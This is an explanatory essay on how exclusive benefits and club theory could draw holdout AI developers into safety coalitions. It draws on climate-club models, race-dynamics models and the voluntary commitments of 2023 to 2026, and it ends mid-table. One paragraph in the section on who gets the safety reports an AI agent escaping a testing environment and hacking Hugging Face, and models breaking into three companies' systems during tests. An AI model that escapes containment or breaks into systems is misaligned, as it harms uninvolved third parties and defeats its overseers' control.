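# Exclusive benefits as a way to draw holdout AI developers into safety coalitions

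## Why some developers stay out, and what an exclusive benefit is

In June 2026 Meta was the only major US AI developer without an agreement to let the federal government review its models, according to The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all had one. Meta told Reuters it hoped to sign soon.

In AI governance, an exclusive benefit is something valuable that a developer can get only by accepting a safety constraint. Such benefits are meant to win over holdouts, which are developers that could join a safety coalition but have not. A safety coalition is a group of developers, sometimes with governments, that accept common constraints by pledge, contract or code. Most of the concern is about frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of general capability.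 Proposed benefits include government testing, help against hackers, chips and electricity, public contracts, lighter supervision, safety certificates, better insurance terms and shared research.

### What a constraint costs

Delay is the most obvious drawback of joining. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which developers offer the US government their "covered frontier models" (those whose cyber capabilities pass the threshold of a classified benchmark) for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. A developer can presumably keep training its next model during those 30 days, so it mainly loses sales.

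A constraint that slows development itself costs more, and how much depends on what rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop. A firm's profit flow is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Suppose the firms start with equal capability and would otherwise both race. If one stops alone for a time T, its profits are multiplied by exp(−αT) and its rival's by exp(βT). If both stop, each firm's profits are multiplied by exp(−(α−β)T), a smaller loss than from stopping alone.

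As an illustration with numbers that are not from the paper, let α be 0.6 and β be 0.4 per year of full-speed work, and let the stop last one month. A firm that stops alone loses about 4.9% of its profit flow, while its rival gains about 3.4%. If both firms stop, each loses about 1.7%. Leaving aside the danger of a disaster, a firm that stops earns about 4.9% less than if it carried on, whatever its rival does. A joint stop therefore reduces each firm's profit fairly little, but neither firm can limit its loss to 1.7% by its own decision.

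Disclosure is a different kind of drawback. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the voluntary agreements under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. A developer that agrees to this has to trust outsiders not to leak its most valuable product while they have access to it in its least protected form.

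Then there is staff. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed on 29 September 2026, requires people to run it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates: an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and, as an aim, an independent board committee meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. These are small sums for the signatories, though the same team would be a much larger share of a small laboratory's payroll. (Meta is one of the six, so a company can be a holdout from one arrangement and a member of another.)

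The cost of lost features is harder for outsiders to estimate. A developer whose model refuses a class of cybersecurity requests also turns away customers who had legitimate reasons to make them, and an unconstrained rival can sell to those customers.

Some constraints therefore demand much more of developers than others, and a long list of signatories may only mean that signing demanded little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a formal model of competing laboratories, makes this point about the Accord. The Accord's commitments concern safety controls and leave each company free to choose how much of its resources to put into research, so in the model the Accord does not slow the race. Its audits can lower risk only through their effect on safety effort.

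### Who gets the safety

A developer that accepts the constraint bears its disadvantages, while the lower chance of catastrophe benefits everyone, including the developers that stayed out.

Harm from AI already reaches people who had no part in causing it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests (Khaleej Times, *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing*, 2026). If better controls prevent another such breach, they protect the targeted company whether or not it helped pay for them.

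Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, meaning that nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one party's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as older examples, and explores treating AI safety as another. Public goods invite free-riding, which here means benefiting from the risk reduction others provide without accepting the same constraint. A developer that skips the testing queue while its five rivals wait in it would be free-riding, if the testing makes the world safer. When enough developers free-ride, they collectively do less for safety than would be best for all of them.

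The shared gain is partly commercial. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a serious AI accident, like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, could destroy public trust in the whole industry, including careful firms. So a careless developer also profits from the trust that careful ones protect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a reason why the market does little to correct this. Many of the harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and they fall on third parties, so they don't appear in the developer's own accounts.

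Free-riding is only part of why developers stay out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates it from race dynamics, in which competitive pressure undermines safety directly. A developer could be willing to contribute its share and still stay out for fear of falling behind. The same pressure affects developers that have already joined. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that rivals can undercut a laboratory's safety spending, so one laboratory's weaker standard gives the others a reason to weaken theirs.

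One rough attempt to measure the two causes against each other, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three laboratories that race with three that coordinate. It estimates how much of the gap between them comes from the contest for commercial leadership and how much comes from each laboratory counting only its own share of the hazard. Removing the contest closes over 90% of the gap if it is done first and 39% if the other cause is removed first, for an average of 65%. These figures come from a single calibration, with safety effort held fixed and research shares constant over time, so the exact values deserve little weight. If the general picture is right, though, an inducement mainly has to make up for lost competitive position, and reminding a holdout of the shared danger will be less effective.

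How much damage a holdout does depends on how the risks of different developers combine. If each developer might cause its own separate accident, every member's restraint removes some danger, and the holdout free-rides on the result. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger instead depends on how far the more capable of two firms has moved ahead of a safety threshold, which itself advances at a steady rate. If the firms are level and only one stops, the frontier moves on as before and the danger is not reduced. A holdout at the front therefore cancels the effect of the coalition's restraint, whereas one that trails adds no danger until it catches up. If this model is right, a coalition should be ready to offer a lot to a leading holdout and rather little to one far behind.

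Sometimes firms need no reward to avoid racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster ends both firms' profits, so each has a selfish reason to prevent it. When the hazard is high enough, pacing, in which the leader holds back near the safety threshold, is an equilibrium (a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone), but racing is not. When the hazard is low, the reverse is true. In between, both are equilibria. Two firms that are level at the safety threshold would do at least as well by pacing, but they may race because each expects the other to. A believable assurance about the rival might then work as well as a reward. Rewards matter more when a developer thinks the danger is small.

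### Benefits that stop at the members

A coalition cannot reserve the benefit of lower catastrophic risk for the developers who helped reduce it. It may be able to reserve other benefits for them, depending on two properties of each benefit.

A good is excludable if its supplier can keep some people from having it. A government can keep developers from seeing an unpublished test, for example, but a safety method in a public paper is available to everyone. A good is rivalrous if one user's share leaves less for others. When AI chips are in short supply, a chip that goes to one developer is unavailable to the next. Chips are also excludable, which makes them private goods. A club good is excludable but not rivalrous. Blomquist and colleagues give satellite networks and academic journals as examples. In AI, a confidential description of how the government will evaluate models would be a club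 good, since ten laboratories can read it as easily as two.

Blomquist and colleagues also observe that safety may be open to all while the tools that produce it are excludable or rivalrous. Exclusive benefits depend on this difference. They need not be club goods in the strict sense, since a rivalrous benefit such as a reserved supply of chips would also work, but with each new member a rivalrous benefit becomes more expensive or leaves less for each member.

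Besides being exclusive, the benefit has to depend on whether a developer contributes to the common aim. The economist Mancur Olson called a reward or penalty that depends on this a selective incentive. An example would be a testing slot that the government gave only to developers who accepted its safety terms.

The US government's evaluation framework shows how a benefit can be exclusive and still fail this test. In August 2026 the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported critics' warning that Washington might be deciding who gets a head start. Yet the White House also invited Meta, which had been outside the testing agreements six weeks earlier, and none of the reports describes signing as a condition of entry. If the White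 House chose companies by size, a small laboratory could not have earned an invitation by accepting a constraint, and a large holdout could have received one without doing so.

### Reward, penalty and compulsion

Anyone who wants a holdout to join can reward members, penalise outsiders, or have the law compel everyone. Exclusive benefits reward members, and withholding them can also work as a penalty for outsiders.

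A reward and a penalty of equal value give a developer the same incentive to join, because only the difference between being in and being out matters to that decision. But the supplier of a reward has to give it to every member, including those who would have joined anyway. A penalty takes few resources to supply if everyone joins, but it leaves a developer that stays out worse off than before the scheme existed, which makes it easier to abuse. Earlier in 2026, the US government penalized Anthropic for keeping a constraint of its own, putting the company on a national-security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

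Whether withholding something counts as a penalty depends on what the outsider would otherwise have had. A new government service for members is a reward, but restricting public contracts to members when they were previously open to all bidders penalizes everyone else, even if the rule is officially called a preference. A reward can also become a penalty over time. Access to the evaluation framework starts as a reward, but once the framework governs how officials treat a model, a laboratory that has never read it is at a real disadvantage.

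Compulsion removes the option of staying out, at least within one jurisdiction, and developers might gain from it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and a firm that adapts its model for a particular use. In some cases, a legal minimum for safety makes the product safer and gives both firms higher payoffs, because the law holds each firm to a commitment it couldn't credibly make to the other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a mandate might also raise the industry's expected profits by preventing an accident that would ruin its reputation. But in the first paper's model, if the minimum is below the safety level the firms would have reached without regulation, the general-purpose developer could cut its own investment in safety, leaving the product only as safe as the law requires.

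That is a fair argument for preferring a good law to any set of inducements. Inducements matter where there is no such law or a developer is outside its jurisdiction, and the prospect of a law can also change how much a developer gains by joining. In May 2026, when CAISI announced three of its agreements, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted reports from the day before that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. A developer that expects a mandate may sign a voluntary agreement to prevent it, in which case the benefit is only part of the reason it joined.

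### Five questions for any inducement

1. **Who supplies it?** The supplier may be a government, an industry body, an insurer or a customer, and it needs a reason of its own to keep supplying. Government terms can change with the government: OpenAI and Anthropic first made their testing agreements in 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the new commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan.

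2. **What does it cost the developer?** The cost is some mixture of delay, staff, disclosure and lost features, and it can be far higher for a leader in a close race than for a company with no rival near it.

3. **Can the supplier keep outsiders from it?** Knowledge leaks, and some suppliers will not want to exclude anyone. A government that tests models in order to find threats to national security has every reason to test the holdout's models too, and in June 2026 the administration was pressing Meta to accept.

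4. **Is it worth more than the constraint?** The benefit has to exceed the cost of joining, less whatever risk reduction the developer's own joining buys for itself. The safety that other members produce does not enter the sum, because the developer gets that either way.

5. **Does the supplier withdraw it on breach?** Participation (joining an agreement) is distinct from compliance (keeping its terms afterwards). A benefit that arrives once, on signature, rewards only the first, while one that a member must keep earning can support both, provided that someone notices the breach. Fudenberg and Koh find that when a firm's internal progress stays hidden until deployment, restraint is harder to sustain, since a longer lag lets the firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. The supplier of a benefit has the same difficulty: it cannot cut off a member for a breach that it has not yet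 seen.

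## How club theory says benefits attract members

The modern theory of clubs began when the economist James Buchanan asked, in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), how many people should share a facility that they own together and can keep others out of. In *Climate change mitigation*, a review of the literature that followed, Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues (2016) write that one member's use of Buchanan's club goods takes little or nothing away from other members until the facility gets crowded. A tennis club therefore gains from new members at first, because they share the costs, but has good reason to stop admitting them once the courts are crowded.

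A tennis club has no free-riders because only paying members can play. A safety coalition can't exclude outsiders from its main benefit, lower risk, so it needs a second benefit that it can reserve for members. Hovi and colleagues, following the political scientists Prakash and Potoski, call such groups voluntary clubs. If each member gets less from the second benefit as more join, existing members would rather keep newcomers out, even though the coalition exists to bring them in.

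Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action*, also from 1965, introduced the idea of selective incentives. Olson expected that in small groups, the smaller members would exploit the larger ones by leaving them to do more than their share.

### Why agreements without rewards stay small or shallow

No court can force a country to stay in a treaty, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving. The coalition is stable if, in addition, no outsider would gain by joining. The economist Scott Barrett used simple models to explain why self-enforcing environmental treaties stay small or require little of their members.

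Dutta and Mateen (2025), in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, model one version with N identical countries, each choosing how much to cut its emissions. A country's payoff is b times the total cuts of all countries, minus ½c times the square of its own cut. A country acting alone cuts by b/c. In a club of K countries, each member cuts by Kb/c, because the club chooses the cuts that are best for it as a whole and so counts the benefit to all K members.

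The following illustration sets b and c to 1 and N to 10. If no club forms, each country gets 9.5.

| Club size | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A club of all ten countries would give each one over four times what it gets in a club of three, but any member could do even better by leaving. It would then cut by 1 instead of 10 and still benefit from the other nine's cuts. For any b and c, members of a club of K are willing to stay only if (K − 1)(K − 3) ≤ 0, so the largest stable club has three members, however many countries there are.

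Agreements can attract more members if they ask for less. Bourany (2024) models climate clubs that use tariffs and finds that they can bring in more countries only with a lower carbon tax. A coalition without rewards or penalties therefore has to choose between a few members who do a lot and many who do little.

Dutta and Mateen also consider letting members pay non-members to cut emissions. The stable club then grows to about half of all countries, and every country is at least as well off as before. The paid countries cut their emissions but stay outside the club. A coalition can therefore pay a holdout for restraint without getting it to join, although a developer that expects such payments has a reason to hold out longer.

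### Nordhaus's trade penalty

The best-known proposal for enlarging a treaty, from Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015), is to penalize countries that stay out. Members would adopt a common target price for carbon and charge a uniform percentage tariff on imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested this with Coalition-DICE, a model in which regions decide whether to take part. The target prices ranged from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, according to Perdana and Tyers (2020).

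Without a tariff, staying out was the best strategy even for China, the United States and the European Union, and the only stable coalitions barely cut emissions. Small tariffs could make a large coalition with deep cuts stable.

One attraction of a tariff is that it gets stronger as the club grows. An exporter can shrug off a tariff in one small market, but each new member adds another market where it has to pay, and fewer places remain to send its goods instead. Using tariffs in this way may violate world trade rules, under which countries cannot normally discriminate between trading partners. (Antitrust law raises a comparable problem for companies that agree to shut out a rival.)

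### Growing a club from a few founders

Nordhaus's model takes a well-designed club as given. Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues (2017), in *The Club Approach*, asked whether a club could grow from a few founders. They simulated 141 actors, counting the EU as one, using real data on income, emissions and vulnerability to climate change. Members had to spend 1% of GDP on cutting emissions. If every country joined, the club would prevent climate damage worth 3% of world output.

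Most countries in the simulation are "reluctant" and join only if it pays. "Enthusiastic" countries found the club at their own expense, but leave if they end up worse off than with no club at all. The club then has two ways to grow:

- **A member benefit.** Members get preferential access to each other's markets. Its value, as a percentage of GDP, is a scale factor times the natural logarithm of the other members' share of world output. At a scale of 0.1, a club of the US and the EU is worth about 0.3% of GDP to each, which is similar to estimates for a real transatlantic trade deal.
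- **Conditional commitments.** Members promise to cut their own emissions further if a particular outsider joins.

The table shows the percentage of global emissions that the final club covers. The first number in each cell is without conditional commitments and the second is with them.

| Founders | No member benefit | Scale 0.1 | Scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 76 |
| United States | 0 / 0 | 41 / 47 | 47 / 77 |
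| European Union | 0 / 0 | 36 / 50 | 61 / 79 |
| US and EU | 0 / 50 | 50 / 56 | 61 / 79 |
| 30 most vulnerable countries | 0 / 30 | 30 / 44 | 30 / 80 |

The top row shows most clearly how the two instruments reinforce each other. When China is the only founder, neither a benefit of 0.2 nor conditional commitments achieve anything alone, but together they produce a club covering 76% of emissions. The member benefit offsets most of the fee, so a fairly small extra promise is enough to persuade an outsider to join. Each country that joins then makes market access more valuable to the next.

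Without conditional commitments, participation rises in steps as the benefit grows. It stays flat at first, rises when a few large emitters join, then stays flat again until nearly everyone else joins in a cascade. So a benefit that is slightly too small may attract no additional members. The final cascade required a benefit scale of about 0.25, which Hovi and colleagues consider very optimistic.

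The simulations also make cooperation easier by assuming that members always comply, everyone believes the conditional promises, and polluting industries don't move to countries outside the club. If climate damage is half as large as assumed, countries cooperate little unless the member benefit is large. Adding military disputes between countries also makes deals harder, mainly because of China's conflicts with the United States and India.

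### What real climate clubs did

*Climate club politics* (Unger, 2026) reviewed 136 publications and found that no climate club of the kind Nordhaus proposed exists. No existing club imposes a tariff on outsiders. Most focus on technical exchange, raising awareness and supporting policy, and many resemble discussion forums.

Their membership lists can also be misleading. Most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, a group of governments and others that want to phase out coal, either used no coal or had nearly phased it out when they joined. They joined because the constraint required little change from them. Under the Global Methane Pledge, about 160 countries adopted a collective target of cutting methane emissions by 30% by 2030, but four years later only a few had concrete plans.

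Hovi and colleagues attribute this record to the lack of exclusive benefits and conditional commitments in existing clubs. If they are right, the record doesn't refute the theory, because nobody has tried a club with these features. But that is also a reason for pessimism, since governments have had years to set one up and have found it politically unattractive.

One difficulty with exclusive benefits is that withholding them can hurt the members. Several environmental agreements, including the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, require joint research but do not encourage members to keep the results from outsiders. Hovi and colleagues report Barrett's explanation that secrecy would work against the members' own interests, because they want outsiders to use cleaner technology. Members of an AI safety coalition would likewise want outsiders to use methods that make AI models safer.

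Huseby, Hovi and Skodvin (2024) argue in *Protecting Future Generations Through Minilateralism* that a club can grow substantially only if it lets anyone who accepts its terms join. Few existing clubs have such open membership.

### When a developer joins

The same reasoning gives a simple condition for an AI developer. Suppose k other developers have already joined. One more will join if

B(k) − C ≥ G(k)

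B(k) is the value of the benefits only members get. C is what a developer loses by accepting the constraint, minus the value of any safety it gets from its own restraint. G(k) is the extra gain from staying outside while k rivals are constrained.

In the example of models that refuse certain cybersecurity requests, C and G come from different customers. C is the business that a developer would lose by refusing its own customers. G(k) is the business that it could win from customers turned away by k members, but would give up by joining. G rises with k because more members turn away more customers.

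This example has five equal firms, with C = 40 and G = 15k. It compares a flat benefit of 60 with a benefit that grows with membership, 45 + 20k.

| Other members (k) | Flat benefit minus C | Growing benefit minus C | Gain from staying out (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 65 | 45 |
| 4 | 20 | 85 | 60 |

With the flat benefit, the first two firms join. The third would get 20 by joining and 30 by staying out, so the coalition stops at two. The growing benefit is worth less to the first firm, but it remains larger than the gain from staying out, so all five join.

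Some of this is because the growing benefit ends up larger. A flat benefit of 100 would also bring in all five firms, but someone would have to supply 500 in total. A growing benefit is easier to supply if the members create it for each other, as countries do when they open their markets. The benefit has to rise by at least as much with each new member as G does, or start high enough to cover the difference.

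A benefit that members divide among themselves does worse. Suppose a government reserves chips worth 300 and splits them equally among members. Three firms would join, since each would get 100, leaving 60 after the constraint, compared with 30 if it stayed out. A fourth would stay out, since it would get only 75 by joining, leaving 35 after the constraint, compared with 45 outside. The government would have spent 300, the same as for five flat benefits of 60, and still have two holdouts.

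Stricter terms raise C. If C goes from 40 to 50, the flat benefit attracts only one firm. With the growing benefit, the first firm to join now loses 5, though every later firm does at least as well inside as outside. The two stable outcomes are that nobody joins or everybody does. A founder that accepts the early loss could bring in the rest, as the enthusiastic countries do in the simulations. If no firm will risk that loss, each could sign on the condition that its signature takes effect once another firm has signed.

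When C reaches 65, a firm will join only if all four others do, and above 65 no coalition is stable. A coalition that gradually tightens its terms could therefore keep every member for a while and then lose them all.

Stricter terms probably also raise G, because an outsider gains more when its rivals are more tightly constrained. If G were 25k in the original example, the coalition would stop at two members even with the growing benefit. With the flat benefit of 60 and G at its original 15k, all five firms would join only if the constraint cost nothing, which would mean a very shallow agreement.

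### How large the outside option is in AI

Climate clubs and AI coalitions differ most in how much an outsider can gain. A country that stays out of a climate club mainly saves money, while a developer that stays out of a safety coalition might take the lead in the industry.

Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula gives a rough idea of the numbers, on the assumption that development itself costs nothing. With the same illustrative values as before (α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 per year), let each firm's profit be 100 if both race. Leaving aside the danger of disaster, the formula gives these costs of stopping:

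| Length of stop | Cost if the rival continues (C) | Cost if the rival also stops (C + G) | Difference (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| One year | 45 | 67 | 22 |

The last column is calculated from unrounded values. Making the halt twelve times longer raises C about ninefold and G more than a hundredfold. A modest benefit might therefore be enough to offset a month's delay before release. A one-year halt would require a benefit worth two thirds of a firm's profit, and the profit difference would last as long as the lead did.

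Fear of disaster can offset these costs, and Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how large the danger has to be. Let g be the speed at which the safety threshold rises, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Two firms that are level at the threshold earn more by jointly keeping pace with it than by racing forever if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). (The effective hazard is the constant risk of disaster that would make racing exactly as profitable as it is under the model's changing risk.)

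With the same α and β and a g of 0.5, the threshold is 10% per year. Above it, pacing together is more profitable. Below it, both firms would earn less by pacing even if they fully trusted each other, so a promise of mutual restraint would not be enough, and the money for an inducement would have to come from outside the two firms.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests an even larger outside option. In its model, three laboratories each choose what fixed share of their computing power to spend on capability research. They compete for a commercial prize during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain.

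Three racing laboratories are assumed to finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the common rule that is best for the three laboratories together, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the probability of catastrophe is 4.1%.

In the model, a laboratory at the racing speed will accept one more month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of this, 0.75 points come from impatience and from each laboratory counting only its own share of the hazard. The rest, about 90% of the total, comes from the contest for the prize.

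However, that 90% comes from how the model is calibrated, not from a measurement. The strength of competition is set to whatever value makes the laboratories choose to spend half their computing power on research, so everything the other causes can't explain is attributed to the contest. If laboratories race partly from habit, or because they think the danger is smaller, the model overstates the contest's role. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination falls from 65% to 44%.

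A partial coalition also achieves less than expected for its size. If one of the three laboratories adopts the coordinated research share, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. An additional competitor makes this worse, because each laboratory then requires a larger safety gain to accept a month of delay.

These results suggest that a coalition could reduce G instead of raising B. If every laboratory in the model published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the coordinated pace without any reward. Real laboratories would publish late and hold some findings back, and foreign rivals could read what they did publish. But any arrangement that makes leading less valuable reduces the benefit needed to attract members. For example, developers could agree to share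 the profits of whichever one comes first.

### What else changes when the members are AI developers

Barrett's limit of three members is far too low for a treaty among nearly 200 countries, but three members would be a majority of five frontier developers. Members of a small group can also monitor each other more easily. However, Barrett's model leaves out commercial competition, so outsiders never take business from members. Adding competition would presumably make the stable coalition smaller.

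Similar members are also harder to recruit one by one. The simulated climate clubs grow partly because some countries can join at little cost, and their membership makes the club more attractive to the rest. When Hovi and colleagues made the countries identical, the results were far less promising. Frontier developers are more alike than countries as different as the United States and Burundi, so a coalition of them may have to recruit most of its members at once.

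The lead in AI can also change within months, whereas a country's share of world emissions changes slowly. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up. A developer that joined such an arrangement while behind would pay almost nothing at first. The constraint would start to cost it money when it caught up. Leaving would then be most tempting, and the coalition would most need a benefit it could still take away.

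Developers also have nothing like a tariff. Countries can use tariffs as leverage because they control borders that outsiders already want to sell across, but a coalition of AI companies has no such control over a holdout's sales. Governments, chip suppliers and large customers do control things a holdout needs, so most of the stronger proposals depend on a supplier outside the coalition.

Developers can create some benefits that grow with membership by pooling what they know. A shared record of attacks on AI models, for example, becomes more useful with each company that contributes to it. Benefits that give members an advantage over rivals may instead lose value as more members join. Hovi and colleagues note that this would probably happen with preferential access to a technology, because the competitive edge shrinks as more countries get it.

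Such a benefit could still attract the last holdout. If four of five developers have faster access to some technology, the fifth is at a disadvantage against all four, and joining would remove that disadvantage. All five would then be accepting the burden of the constraint without gaining an advantage over the others in return.

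## Who joined and who refused, 2023 to 2026

Between July 2023 and September 2026, leading AI developers joined four main voluntary safety arrangements. None of the four reserved much for its members.

| Arrangement | Date | Members | Notable absentees | Stated benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July and September 2023 | July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024 | xAI | None reserved for members |
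| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; Amazon and Meta from May 2024 | Amazon and Meta until 2024 | Shared safety and security practices |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI; four more later, including Nvidia | Apple, DeepSeek | None reserved for members |
| The Accord | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Apple, Microsoft | Public confidence; a part in setting standards |

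Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined all four. Amazon and Microsoft joined every one except the Accord.

### What the early pledges required

Companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023 made eight promises. They agreed to test their models for dangers before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model) and let outsiders report vulnerabilities. They also agreed to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, research the risks to society and build AI that helps with major social problems. The commitments set no penalty for breaking a promise, and the largest developers were probably already doing some of this.

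Companies that signed late were not always holding out. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* describes how the Biden administration negotiated the commitments in rounds, so it may not have asked the eight September signatories to join in July. Apple signed a year after the first group, about six weeks after it announced its Apple Intelligence features. Before then, it had few products that the promises would have covered.

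Four of the July signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in the same month. Of the four arrangements, it comes closest to a club in the economist's sense, because its members can exchange information that outsiders don't get.

The Seoul commitments were more specific. Each signatory promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company assessed those risks and at what thresholds it would act. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it was not to develop or deploy the model. This constraint was less strict than it appears, because the companies set the thresholds themselves.

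### How well the signatories kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. The scores are based on what each company has publicly disclosed, using a rubric that breaks the eight commitments into detailed criteria. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was 52% in the first version of the study and 54% in another version.

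The worst results were for protecting model weights. The average score there was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. A firm with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it, and the rubric gives credit only for what has been published. So if a government had offered a benefit to every signatory that protected its weights, it could not have used the public record to decide who qualified.

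In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to Amazon's press office asking for a statement of the company's progress on the White House commitments and on a separate accord about AI in elections. It gave the office about four weeks to answer (Brennan Center 2025). A press office's statement is weak evidence of compliance, because the company chooses what to put in it.

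The Seoul promise is easier to check because it committed each company to publishing a framework by February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, all of them Seoul signatories. So at most twelve of the twenty signatories met the deadline, and xAI's framework was still a draft. The twelve included Amazon, Microsoft and all six companies that later signed the Accord. The companies without frameworks were therefore mostly some way behind the frontier, so the missing frameworks matter less for safety than one would expect from the count alone.

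Publishing on time also doesn't show whether a framework is good. A company could meet the deadline with thresholds too high to ever affect its plans.

Several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* still called the pledges a good first step. Companies can adopt a pledge faster than a legislature can pass a law, and policymakers can see how a pledge works in practice before they write it into law.

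### The White House Accord

The Accord began with a conversation at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles the industry could agree on.

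*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan 2026) reports that Zuckerberg sent other executives a draft of the industry's pledge before their lunch with President Trump on 29 September, and that Huang helped gather support. Two of Politico's sources said that administration officials also helped shape the text. So Meta, which had been the main US holdout from government testing in June, was the pledge's chief author.

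The Accord fits on one page, excluding signatures. It describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. IANS sets out these layers in detail. The original text had no deadlines, but members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026 and agreed on dates, Reuters reported, citing a White House statement.

| Layer | What the company promises | Date agreed on 3 December |
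|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure models do not hack into systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
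| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the process and receive the reports of both sets of auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, and that the companies will carry them out in any case.

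Six people signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, so the White House lists SpaceX as the member. The administration met the same six companies on 3 December, which suggests nobody had joined in the two months since the signing.

Nothing in the Accord is legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. However, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Semafor, notes that the December agreement did not fully define the "critical areas" that the internal controls must monitor. A company could therefore hire its auditor on time before anyone has decided what the auditor should examine.

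### What the absentees said

Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two executives of the software company Palantir attended the lunch without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The article doesn't say why any of them didn't sign. AMD and Palantir are not frontier developers, so their missing signatures mean little. It is harder to explain why Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign, because both had joined every earlier arrangement.

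| Company | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Signed the White House commitments a year late | None known |
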